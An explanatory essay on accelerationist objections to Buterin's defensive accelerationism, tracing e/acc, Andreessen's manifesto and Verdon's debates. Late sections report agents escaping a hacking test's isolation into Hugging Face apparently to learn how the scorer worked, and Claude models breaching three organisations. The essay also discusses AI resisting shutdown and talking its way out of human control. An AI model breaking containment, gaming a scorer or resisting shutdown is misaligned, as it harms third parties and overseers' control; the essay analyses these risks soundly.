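# Accelerationist objections that defensive accelerationism concedes too much to AI safety

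## What is defensive accelerationism, and what was it a reply to?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the view that people should prioritise accelerating technologies that favour defence and decentralisation. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023. The "d" also stands for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". Buterin is enthusiastic about technology in general but makes one large exception for superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), which he wants treated with unusual care.

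The exception put Buterin between two groups that were already arguing. The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, and who work to prevent it. Some want governments to slow AI development. Effective accelerationists want it to go as fast as possible, and they and their allies often call people on the safety side "doomers", a loose label that covers both people who expect catastrophe and people who think the risk deserves some precaution. Buterin took ideas from both groups, and accelerationists have objected that he took too much from the safety side.

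### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, holds that technological progress, including AI, should go as fast as possible. It started in May 2022, when a user called "Beff Jezos" announced it on Twitter. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, several readers replied by asking what it was. "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, founder and chief executive of the hardware company Extropic. In July 2022, he and a second pseudonymous founder of e/acc, "bayeslord", set out their reasoning.

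Jezos and bayeslord (2022) begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with physics. They claim that matter with energy flowing through it tends to settle into arrangements that capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder), and that life and intelligence are such arrangements. They conclude that the universe favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, and that people should help this process along.

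The more practical half of the *Notes* concerns markets. Firms and states compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources tend to flow to those that are useful to the wider civilisation. The *Notes* treat this process as a form of intelligence. They argue that a regulator who tries to steer the same economy has incomplete information, a model far simpler than the economy itself, and a chain of command that fails if the people at the top are corrupt. They also argue that regulation reduces variety, and apply to society a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which states that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. The *Notes* conclude that a society which suppresses variety adapts more slowly, and that the free market should find the uses for a new technology.

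Fisher's theorem describes natural selection, so its extension to economies is an analogy. The point about what regulators can know is familiar in economics and needs no thermodynamics. A bigger gap in the physical argument is that, even if nature favours civilisations that use more energy, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help, or that humans will be the ones who benefit. Jezos and bayeslord are open about the second point, professing no particular allegiance to biological life, and Verdon counts himself among the "post-humanists", who expect intelligence to move to other substrates to spread to the stars. They reply to "AGI alarmists" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) that human intelligence would never have emerged if earlier species had feared their own evolutionary offshoots.

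### Andreessen's manifesto

Techno-optimism, the belief that technology and markets are the main source of human progress, is broader than e/acc. The version that matters for this debate comes from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He had already published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", in June 2023, as Meyer (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

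The manifesto, dated 16 October 2023, consists mostly of declarations, about 108 of them in 5,200 words according to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. One of its 15 parts is titled "The Techno-Capital Machine", a phrase similar to the "technocapital singularity" that the e/acc founders wanted to bring nearer. In another part, "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. According to VentureBeat, these include ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for investors), "trust and safety", "social responsibility" and "tech ethics". He is harshest about attempts to hold back AI, which he calls "a form of murder", a phrase quoted in the 404 Media headline *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. The argument is that AI will save lives, so people will die if it is delayed.

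Noah Smith, an economics writer and techno-optimist, endorsed Andreessen's manifesto but also wrote his own version in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, because Andreessen's did not quite express what he believed.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin (2023) published his answer, *My techno-optimism*, on 27 November. He agrees with much of what Andreessen says. He argues that a century of rising life expectancy outweighs even the world wars, and that delaying technology by a single decade would do enormous harm. He says that arguments for slowing progress make him very uneasy. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. In his view, the world puts too much effort into some kinds of technology and too little into others, and the pursuit of profit will not correct the balance by itself.

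Buterin's evidence comes from the environment. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate had attracted engineers and persuaded companies and governments to fund research. He concludes that one generation of technology often repairs the damage of the last, but that people have to make this happen because no inexorable "techno-capital machine" does it for them. These cases support him against the claim that markets choose well unaided. They apply less easily to superintelligence, because in each case people could already measure the harm when they acted.

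The direction he prefers is towards defence. Switzerland is his example: mountains make the country hard to invade, and he thinks this is part of the reason why it can afford weak central government and frequent referendums. Where people can protect themselves cheaply, they have less need of a powerful protector. Buterin applies the idea in four domains:

- Physical defence, which is mainly a matter of infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. Starlink's satellite internet kept Ukraine connected during the war.
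- Biological defence. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency, pays for air filtering so that airborne diseases spread less, whether or not anyone has identified them yet.
- Cyber defence, for cases where reasonable people easily agree on who the attacker is. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing the facts behind it, lets someone show that they hold a country's passport without revealing who they are.
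- Information defence, for cases where they don't easily agree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter, displays the notes that users from across the political spectrum approve of, in preference to the most popular ones.

D/acc draws on an older idea called differential technological development, which means choosing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Buterin traces it to the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has strong ties to AI safety. He says people should promote defence-favouring technologies and discourage offence-favouring ones, so d/acc involved slowing some technologies as well as speeding up others from the beginning. He admits that the sorting is imperfect. Nuclear weapons favour attack, nuclear power is roughly neutral, and some technologies fall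 on both sides. He also admits to stretching the word "defence" when he applies it to tools that help communities reach agreement. He still considers the principle sound, just as people can disagree about whether a given tax reduces freedom and still value freedom.

Buterin treats AI separately from other technologies because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake the human one. He takes the possibility of human extinction seriously but calls the case for it speculative. He also has two worries that do not depend on extinction. Humans might survive as something like pets of the machines, comfortable but without any real say. Or a small elite might use AI to watch and control a whole country, leaving no distant province where opponents could regroup.

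Buterin rejects the two remedies he heard most often. The first is a single international body that builds superintelligence on everybody's behalf. He objects that people do not trust anyone with such power, and cites nine small polls he ran on social media, in all of which majorities preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI to a monopoly over it. The polls are weak evidence for restraint as such, because respondents could choose only between monopoly and delay, not the accelerationist answer of letting everyone build. That answer is close to the second remedy, "polytheistic AI", in which many competing systems keep one another in check. Buterin uses Ethereum to argue that such a balance takes effort. The share of the network running its most popular software, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45% only because the community worked at it. He expects a balance among superintelligent systems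 to be even less stable, because the strongest could improve itself and get far ahead of the others.

He would build AI that people use as a tool, with closer and closer links between people and AI, eventually through brain-computer interfaces. He argues that this gives developers something to do, whereas the safety movement seems mainly to tell them to stop.

### An offer to both camps

Buterin wanted accelerationists to recognise the proposal as their own. Near the end of the essay, he explains how d/acc fits with various philosophies. He tells e/acc readers that it is "a subspecies of e/acc", only "much more selective and intentional". For effective altruists, he describes it as a re-branding of their idea of differential technology development, with more weight on liberal and democratic values. He tells libertarians that it accepts government intervention now, at least if cultural pressure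 fails, to prevent a greater loss of freedom later. In the acknowledgements, he thanks both Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

Buterin agrees with e/acc that American drug regulators are far too slow, and that bioethicists count deaths in failed trials but overlook deaths from late approvals. He disagrees with it about military technology, where he thinks its enthusiasm requires faith that America will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future. Two days after Buterin's essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that it combined ideas people usually take to be in tension. Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, found the essay more nuanced in many ways than the positions on either side, and said the difference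 was Buterin's emphasis on decentralisation and democratic decisions.

Whether d/acc is a kind of e/acc depends on how e/acc is defined. Buterin has a fair claim to membership if e/acc is a general enthusiasm for faster progress, but his claim looks much weaker if it is the doctrine of the 2022 *Notes*, whose central idea is to let the market find the direction of progress. Most objections to d/acc start from the second definition.

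Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, widened the difference. The criticism he had found most compelling came from the AI safety side, which argued that if superintelligence could arrive within about six years, speeding up the good technologies is not enough and somebody must also slow down the bad ones. He granted that his first essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He now supported legal liability for harm done with AI, which could fall on the user, the deployer that offers the system as a service, or the developer that builds it. If liability proved too weak, he would support a soft pause, a temporary cut of 90 to 99% in the world's available industrial computing power for one to two years. He called both measures stopgaps to gain time for defensive technology. The same essay criticised people who want decentralised acceleration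 without the defensive part, a position he described as e/acc, but decentralised. In his view, they have no good answer if technology favours attackers or if AI systems disempower humans as a whole.

By then d/acc had some institutional support. Buterin had discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First ran a "def/acc" programme that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, gave the subject a full day in November 2024, including a short talk by Buterin, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and a discussion between Buterin and the economists Hanson and Dourado, *d/acc closing panel* (2024). The two sides met most directly on a podcast from Andreessen's firm, where Buterin and Verdon debated. The episode notes to a16z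 crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describe a choice between pushing progress forward as quickly as possible and accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. The firm reposted the episode, hosted by Eddy Lazzarin, as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (a16z, 2026).

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | "Beff Jezos" announces effective accelerationism on Twitter. |
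| 10 July 2022 | Jezos and bayeslord publish *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. |
| June 2023 | Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World". |
| 16 October 2023 | Andreessen publishes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board tries to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sets off a public argument about the dangers of superintelligence. |
| 27 November 2023 | Buterin publishes *My techno-optimism* and introduces d/acc. |
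| 2024 | Buterin discusses d/acc on the 80,000 Hours podcast. |
| November 2024 | Devcon holds a day of talks on d/acc. |
| 5 January 2025 | Buterin publishes *d/acc: one year later*, which adds liability and the soft pause. |
| 9 April 2026 | a16z reposts the debate between Buterin and Verdon. |

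## What have accelerationists said against it?

When accelerationists made arguments that apply to d/acc, they were usually criticizing AI safety in general and didn't mention Buterin. The main exception is a long debate about d/acc in March 2026.

Buterin illustrated his disagreement with accelerationists in three pictures of a path. People who are against technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead. Accelerationists see dangers behind and utopia ahead. Buterin also sees dangers behind, but he sees the path ahead forking, with some bad branches. An accelerationist can deny that the bad branches exist, or agree that they do and object to what Buterin would do about them.

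### The objections in order of date

Andreessen's manifesto and the *Notes* by Jezos and bayeslord predate Buterin's defensive accelerationism, but their arguments still apply wherever he wants to slow a technology down.

In December 2023, days after Buterin's essay, Forbes exposed Verdon as the man behind the Beff Jezos account. Later that month he spoke at length under his own name on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Meanwhile, readers of LessWrong, a forum with close ties to AI safety, were trying to work out what he believed. One reconstruction, *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, describes e/acc as a philosophy of "alignment by default". On this account, markets push their participants towards producing value, and an AI that killed everyone would destroy value, so acceleration will not lead to one. If that is right, Buterin does not need to make an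 exception for superintelligence. But markets serve whoever can pay, so the argument holds only while people keep most of the purchasing power.

In February 2024, Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture. According to *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, Verdon dodged Leahy's questions for a while and then agreed that some technologies should possibly be banned. This account is second-hand, but the listener who wrote it felt somewhat closer to e/acc in practice and had little reason to invent a concession. If Verdon did say this, he and Buterin agree that society may sometimes have to stop a technology, but differ over which ones and who decides.

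A longer review, *on the debate between jezos and leahy*, gave Verdon as he appeared in that debate a separate name, "Actually Based Beff Jezos". Verdon later said that he had constructed the online persona deliberately, in a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He said that social media pushes opinion towards two extremes and that policy follows wherever opinion clusters. Almost everyone in Bay Area AI was on the safety side when he arrived, he said, so he took the opposite extreme, even if his own opinions lay somewhere in between. He also found that a hundred short posts a day reached far more people than one careful argument. "We won, right? At least for now," he said of the result. His long interviews are therefore a better guide to his views than his posts.

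The remaining items are less substantial. The cryptocurrency podcast Bankless introduced its interview with Verdon by saying that he thinks AI doomers are wrong and are "taking humanity in the worst possible direction". a16z lists an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause" featuring Eddy Lazzarin, who moderated the 2026 debate. Buterin's soft pause is an obvious target for such a case, although the title does not mention him.

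| Date | Who | Objection | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A reconstruction in *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* | Markets will keep AI from destroying what people value. | Reconstruction by others |
| February 2024 | Verdon against Leahy, as reported in *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* | Verdon defends acceleration but allows that some technologies might deserve a ban. | AI safety in general; second-hand |
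| Undated | Verdon on Bankless | Doomers are leading humanity the wrong way, and AI should speed up. | AI safety in general |
| Undated | Lazzarin, in an episode that a16z lists | Governments and companies should not pause AI. | AI safety in general, going by the title |
| 25 March 2026 | Verdon against Buterin, on the a16z crypto show | Going faster is better than going carefully. | D/acc by name |
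| July 2026 | Verdon on Manifold | Fear of AI makes disaster likelier, suppresses useful variety and concentrates power. | AI safety in general |

None of the objections cited here date from 2025, although Buterin endorsed liability and the soft pause in January of that year. Much of the dispute took place in short posts, which are hard to collect, and some of them may well have attacked both proposals by name.

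### The debate of March 2026

Buterin and Verdon talked for 98 minutes on the a16z crypto show. Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z crypto, moderated, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, joined them. According to a16z crypto's chapter times, they spent about 21 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation before reaching "the core disagreement". They gave 18 minutes to open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally, and about as long to autonomous agents and artificial life. They spent eight minutes on whether to slow AI down, the question on which Buterin has moved furthest from e/acc.

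The show's description sums up d/acc as "accelerate, but carefully, or risk losing control". Apart from the word "defensive" in the name, the summary leaves out the technologies Buterin wants to speed up, which makes d/acc sound like a slower version of e/acc.

The published notes list the questions but don't attribute answers to either man, and the machine-generated summaries in circulation are too unreliable to supply them. But both have addressed the same questions elsewhere, Buterin in his essays and Verdon in an interview with Hsu on Manifold. Verdon recorded the interview for a documentary called *Machine God* in Berkeley during Manifest, a conference popular with people who worry about AI. Hsu agreed with Verdon on most points and challenged him only lightly. Neither man mentioned Buterin or d/acc in the interview.

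Verdon's two answers on whether anyone can steer acceleration are hard to reconcile. He told Manifold that progress is inevitable and that he is at peace with every path it might take. Later he said the world is "way more steerable than you think". He wants to steer public opinion, American policy and the "tech tree", the branching order in which each invention makes others possible. He thinks that without his optimism, the hardware Extropic is developing might have arrived 20 years later.

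If one founder can do that, people do choose the direction of technology to some extent. Buterin asked for this when he called for "active human intention". So the two disagree more about who should steer technology than about whether it can be steered. Verdon trusts founders, investors and a change in culture to do it, while Buterin is willing to use the law as well.

They are further apart on entropy and growth. Verdon measures a civilisation by how much free energy it captures, meaning roughly the energy available for useful work. He also wants as much intelligence as possible, so he told Manifold that the ultimate good is the power a civilisation uses, in watts, multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. Extropic works on intelligence per watt, and Verdon spoke of a 10,000-fold gain.

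The product is the same whether people or machines do the thinking. Buterin, by contrast, measures progress by its effect on human lives, as his argument from life expectancy shows. Cheap energy and better medicine score well on either measure. The two measures would give different results if machines could one day put the energy to better use without people.

Verdon accepts this consequence. He said that humans who stay biologically as they are will gradually lose fitness and die out, so they should "accelerate or die" by re-engineering their genes or merging with machines. He compared critics who find this too indifferent to humanity with people who shouted at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre. The comparison is weak because astronomers could check Galileo's claim about where the planets are, but no observation can establish that captured energy matters more than human welfare.

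Verdon and Buterin come closest to agreeing on who should own AI. Verdon told Manifold that the greatest danger is a huge gap in capability, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and control them. He wants everyone to own a computer and a personal AI that keeps learning from its owner, and he supports open-source AI as an imperfect way to get there. Buterin fears the same gap but doubts that rivals would stay evenly matched, as he argued in his case against "polytheistic AI".

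Verdon answers that physical limits on computation rule out an overnight leap. Even if he is right, a leader could pull away over several years. Verdon said that Anthropic, the AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, seems close to creating a "singleton", a single AI that dominates all others. If so, competition has not stopped one company from getting that close. He would presumably reply that people should join rival labs and contribute to open source, as he advised in the interview.

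Verdon thinks people misjudge autonomous machines by imagining them as greedy humans. He told Manifold that today's AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival. They start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, like the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories. He allowed that this could change, and said that a movement to unplug the machines and bomb their data centres would then provoke them into fighting back. He wants people to think about how their culture could help machines survive, as well as how machines could serve human wishes.

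That is very different from Buterin's preference for AI as a tool. It also partly concedes the argument of the safety movement, which warns, among other things, about machines that would fight to stay switched on. Verdon attributes this behavior to provocation rather than to design, as the safety movement does, but both describe machines that people can no longer safely turn off.

Verdon and Buterin unexpectedly agree about defence. When Greer asked about a pause, Verdon replied that the remedy for harmful uses of AI is better AI, which can make computer and biological systems more robust. Buterin wants faster progress in four domains, including cyber and biological defence. Both also expect people and machines to merge to some degree. Verdon would presumably leave the defensive work to the market, but Buterin complains that the market does too little of it.

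### Does talk of doom help to bring it about?

Verdon began the interview by claiming that people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely. He calls this process "hyperstition", a word associated with the philosopher Nick Land for an idea that makes itself real. He explains it using the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, which holds that a brain can close the gap between what it expects and what it observes either by changing its expectations or by acting until the world matches them. Verdon told Manifold that a car goes where the driver looks. In his view, people who can picture only a future in which a hostile AI takes over end up steering towards it.

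His best example is the AI industry. He said that writers on AI safety described human-level AI so vividly that founders recognised a hugely profitable product and used the movement to recruit clever people who already believed in it. He made the point after John Greer, one of the film-makers, recalled that Sam Altman once gave credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI catastrophe. Greer added that people at the conference regretted having helped to advance AI capabilities, so part of the safety movement accepts something like this charge.

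It is less clear that fear hastened AI development. By Verdon's own account, the founders took from those writers the belief that human-level AI was possible and would be extremely useful. Accelerationists spread the same belief with more enthusiasm. If vivid descriptions of powerful AI bring it closer, Andreessen's manifesto must have contributed too.

In Verdon's biological example, people become so obsessed with terrible viruses that they start exploring dangerous designs, and one leaks from a laboratory. The harm comes from making the virus. Balvi, the fund that pays for air filtering, responds to the same fear without making anything dangerous. Most of what Buterin wants to build also avoids that risk. Community Notes doesn't give anyone practice at spreading falsehoods, and a proof of citizenship that hides the holder's name doesn't help anyone develop an attack.

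Cyber defence is a harder case for Buterin's position, because a tool that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Verdon said that Anthropic trained a model specifically for offensive cyber work, and that this decision led to the company's trouble with the US government over its models Fable and Mythos. He gave no evidence about how Anthropic trained the two models. A model that is very good at writing software may also be good at breaking it, regardless of what its makers were worried about.

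Verdon's reasoning also implies that public alarm about the ozone layer should have made the damage worse, but it helped to end it. He does not follow his own rule either. When Hsu asked him on Manifold for his nightmare, he said he almost didn't want to think about it, in case he gave the doomers ideas, and then described a world government with a single AI that manufactures consent while democracy becomes an illusion. He also argued that a fast-growing civilisation would be able to protect itself from asteroids, while a stagnant one would have persuaded itself not to think about them, which is a good reason to think about disasters in advance.

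The objection survives only as a narrower warning that fear does harm when it leads people to build the thing they are afraid of. Anyone making this objection to d/acc would have to show that this happens with each technology, and the case looks weak except for some cyber tools.

### Three charges

The objections to d/acc are that it accepts the wrong premises, makes the wrong policies more respectable, and helps the wrong people gain power. Verdon made a version of each argument on Manifold, but he was criticizing the safety movement, not Buterin.

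**Wrong premises.** Besides self-fulfilling doom, Verdon used the argument from variety in the *Notes*, this time against caution about AI. He thinks doomers cannot bear uncertainty and so try to reduce variance, the spread of possible outcomes, until only a future they can control is left. He said the largest gains come from rare successes that nobody predicted. Hsu put it to him that doomers would take as much variance as they could get if they could reduce the risk of it going very badly for humans. Verdon answered that this is impossible because removing the extreme outcomes also removes the breakthroughs.

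D/acc attempts exactly that trade, so it matters a great deal whether Verdon is right. He compared caution to keeping money out of the stock market, which keeps it safe but stops it from growing. The comparison works only for investors who can survive their losses. Suppose someone bets everything they have ten times in a row, each time with a 90% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. The average result is about 357 times the original stake, but the chance of having anything left is only about 35%. Start-ups can take such risks because other firms replace the ones that fail. An appeal to variance cannot settle the two sides' dispute over whether anyone would be left to try again after a failure with superintelligence.

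**Wrong policies.** Greer asked whether Verdon would want China to pause if America did. Verdon replied that even if the two countries made a deal, they would secretly carry on because the gains from AI are too large. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons because he regards them as purely destructive, whereas he thinks intelligence mostly creates order. Instead of a pause, he wants to extend the US First Amendment's protection of free speech to "synthetic speech" and create an equivalent of the Second Amendment's right to bear arms for computing power. He fears that governments could otherwise ban powerful chips for everyone else and use their own to stay in charge.

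Verdon is less absolute about regulation than his slogans suggest. He said he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is needed. He argues that because little information reaches the people at the top of a society, they should send few instructions down. His model is the Federal Reserve, which he described as making one choice and leaving the rest to companies. For AI, he thinks no regulation is best until people understand the technology, and that every current proposal has the wrong scope.

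Buterin's measures are better than most by Verdon's own standard. Under a soft pause, governments would set one number, the share of industrial computing power to switch off, and liability would leave companies to decide how to avoid doing harm. Verdon would still object to both for now, but more because of the harm from delay and the risk of cheating than because of the limits on what governments can know.

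The worry about respectability fits Verdon's theory of how policy gets made. If policy settles where opinion clusters, a famous technologist who supports liability and a conditional pause can shift that cluster, even if he has reservations. An accelerationist could reasonably find him more troublesome than Yudkowsky, whom few in the technology industry would mistake for an ally. Verdon did not draw this conclusion about Buterin. He also said that the argument has moved from thesis and antithesis to synthesis, and d/acc could be that synthesis.

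Hsu reasoned that preventing dangerous AI requires controlling AI everywhere, because a single country that carried on, such as Singapore, would win. That would take a world government, and whoever ran it could control everybody else. Verdon added that concentrated power attracts people who want it for themselves. He said they exploit the public's wish to do the right thing, much as parasites exploit the body's defences.

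He agreed with Hsu that most doomers mean well, and said he was more worried about "their bosses or their boss's boss". He called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a good person who may not realise how dishonest others can be. He added that Amodei could lose his company to someone worse. As in the *Notes*, he objected that a hierarchy depends on whoever is at the top, whereas a decentralised system can keep working after losing a part.

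Buterin would agree with nearly all of this, which is why he rejected a single international body to build superintelligence. The charge must therefore be that his policies would concentrate power despite his intentions. Verdon spoke of a "weird correlation" between doomer arguments and regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms or officials they were meant to restrain, but he offered no cases beyond his fears about Anthropic. Whether the charge is right depends on who would enforce liability and the limits on computing power, and which companies could afford to comply.

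## Does defensive accelerationism depend on believing that AI could end humanity?

The case for restraining AI rests on four claims, the doom premises:

- Timing: superintelligence may come soon.
- Control: it may escape human control.
- Harm: it may do irreversible harm.
- Delay: coordinated delay can make it safer.

Accelerationists tend to reject these beliefs as a group, but a person can hold some without the others. Verdon expects very capable machines and does not fear them. Someone else might expect AI to escape control and still oppose a pause because rival countries would cheat. Accelerationists accuse Buterin of holding all of these beliefs and argue that d/acc makes no sense without them.

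### Which premises does Buterin accept?

Buterin accepts all four, some more firmly than others. On timing, he told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put some probability on five years, some on 50 and some on 500. A year later, *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answered a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027 and the result by 2030 is either utopia or the death of everyone. Buterin expected it to take longer. He noted that the length of task AI systems can do unaided had been doubling about every seven months, a trend that would let them work alone for the length of a human career by the mid-2030s.

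The trend has since steepened. METR, which measures it, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and at that pace the same extrapolation reaches a whole career around 2030. Nobody knows whether the trend will last. Buterin also raised the doubt that today's models may be good at matching patterns in existing human thought but bad at original thinking.

In 2023, Buterin put his p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at about 10%. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that it had slipped to 9% or maybe 8%, partly because AI seemed to have improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before. He suspected that the earlier jump came from an unrepeatable discovery that spending vastly more on training was worthwhile. He also saw signs that companies had become more careful, and he was glad that the risk was no longer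 an obscure interest. METR's figures are evidence against a slowdown in progress, so it would be unwise to treat 8% as his view today. He gave no new number in the 2025 essay.

Estimates like these are guesses, and informed people disagree enormously. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x risk*, Shapira put his own figure at around 50% and Hanson's below 1%. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours and shares his rough estimate, called it almost the most inconvenient probability to have. Wiblin would speed AI up for its benefits if the risk were one in 1,000 and would want a massive change of course if it were one in two, but between 1% and 10% he finds it unclear what to do. Buterin agreed and compared the risk to Covid, which was too deadly to ignore but not deadly enough for everyone to agree on shutdowns. People with an estimate like his have good reason to take precautions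 and much less reason to stop AI development altogether, which is roughly the position d/acc takes.

He is most definite that delay would make AI safer. In the 2025 essay he wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in 10 years than in three, and less risky still in 30. According to a news flash on Coinlive, he said in the March 2026 debate that eight years would be safer than four. But he didn't support Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres. He replied that policymakers and engineers should build a way to pause later, in case the risk grows, rather than slow AI down now (Stocktwits, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*, 2025).

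### Why does he make an exception for AI?

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the answer depends on which history people compare AI with. They could compare it with 500 years of inventions such as the printing press, which made some people angry and then gave everyone more freedom, or with the much rarer cases of more intelligent or powerful species replacing weaker ones, often unkindly. He granted that AI has so far been entirely a tool, but he expects this to change because AI keeps passing the tests that people propose as proof of something uniquely human. He thinks that in 2022 or 2023 it passed the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

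A machine could pass any number of tests and still be a tool, so he needs some reason to think that people would lose control of it. He gave two in his 2023 essay, in passages that Nielsen quotes and discusses. First, civilisations that let machines decide would outperform those in which humans insisted on staying in charge, because a superintelligence would be more intelligent and better informed than the person giving it orders. Second, the machines might take control for themselves. He asks readers to imagine that they are legally the slave of an eight-year-old child, and expects that most could talk the child into signing a paper that sets them free.

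Nielsen finds this plausible but thinks it needs more work. He points out that chess is very competitive and that computers play it far better than people, yet they show no sign of taking over the world championship. This is a fair reason not to assume that ability brings control. But humans keep the championship because the rules exclude computers and spectators want to watch people play. An army that excluded more capable AI for similar reasons would risk losing to one that used it.

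The argument about competition doesn't depend on a hostile AI or on anyone dying, and neither do Buterin's fears about power. A dictator who wants a war today needs soldiers willing to fight it, whereas one with a robot army could start a war in an evening. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities already let protests go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify who came, and knock on their doors days or months later. This surveillance doesn't require superintelligence. He thinks his essay won over both camps partly because he took the danger of an AI-run tyranny as seriously as extinction. Wiblin suspected that the essay was the only thing that both Marc Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared with approval.

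### The case against the premises

Andreessen complains in "Why AI Will Save the World" that predictions of AI catastrophe are unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know when danger was near. The complaint is serious because if people who predict catastrophe treat every well-behaved AI as one that hasn't turned on humans yet, no evidence can reassure them, and a government that waits for reassurance will never get it.

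Buterin partly agrees, and said in 2023 that everyone should be wary of speculative stories with many steps. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he tested such a story by checking whether its assumptions were consistent. *AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He argues that either these copies could produce software free of dangerous flaws, in which case defenders would have secure software, or they would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

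Accelerationists also make an untested forecast when they say that AI will stay safe after it overtakes people. It would help if both sides said in advance what would change their minds. In *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, for example, a viewer wrote that "we'd probably need to slow down" if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on. The viewer thought that Verdon felt much the same.

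Andreessen also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. Animals evolved to want to survive, but AI is code that people build, own and control, and he thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This is a good reply to anyone who pictures AI as an ambitious human, but it doesn't address Buterin's argument that competition leads people to hand over decisions to AI because doing so gives them an advantage. A machine can also do harm without any ambition if breaking its limits helps it complete its task.

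Two events in July 2026 made that possibility less theoretical. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

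Both cases support the control premise, and they are uncomfortably close to the Minecraft example. The main difference is that people had set these agents to practise hacking, while the imaginary one was supposed to collect diamonds. In Anthropic's case, whoever set up the tests is also partly to blame.

But neither case establishes the harm premise. The companies found out what their agents had done and could still act. Slipping past the limits of a test doesn't show that an AI could survive a determined effort to shut it down, let alone defeat everyone who tried. To cause irreversible harm, the AI would have to be far stronger than all its opponents together, or do that harm before anyone noticed.

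Accelerationists also rely on "alignment by default", the idea that markets will keep AI friendly because companies that sell untrustworthy AI lose customers. Jezos and bayeslord go further in the *Notes*, saying there is no need to worry about intelligent machines without consciousness because conscious ones will outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this, and even if they are right, it would not protect humans from the conscious machines.

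Buterin sees competition as part of the problem because it rewards whoever leaves humans out of decisions. He also thinks the main risk comes from actors close to the military, and an army does not lose customers when its weapons are hard to control. The market argument is strong when a product fails quickly and the buyer suffers, which helps explain why chatbots mostly do what people ask. It is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders or the loss is too big for any company to bear.

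This leaves the hope that many AI systems will check one another. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he sees the appeal, and that any political theory based on human history would favour this over a single all-powerful AI. But he worries that a small lead will widen if growth is faster than exponential, whereas the leader's advantage would stay in proportion if every system grew exponentially at the same rate.

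Suppose that each system improves at a rate proportional to the square of its capability, and that one starts 10% ahead. By the time the follower is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the leader is 100 times as capable as it was, and 11 times as capable as the follower. A sudden breakthrough would be even worse. Whoever first found a way to multiply computing power by 100, for example, could use it to find the other improvements before anybody else.

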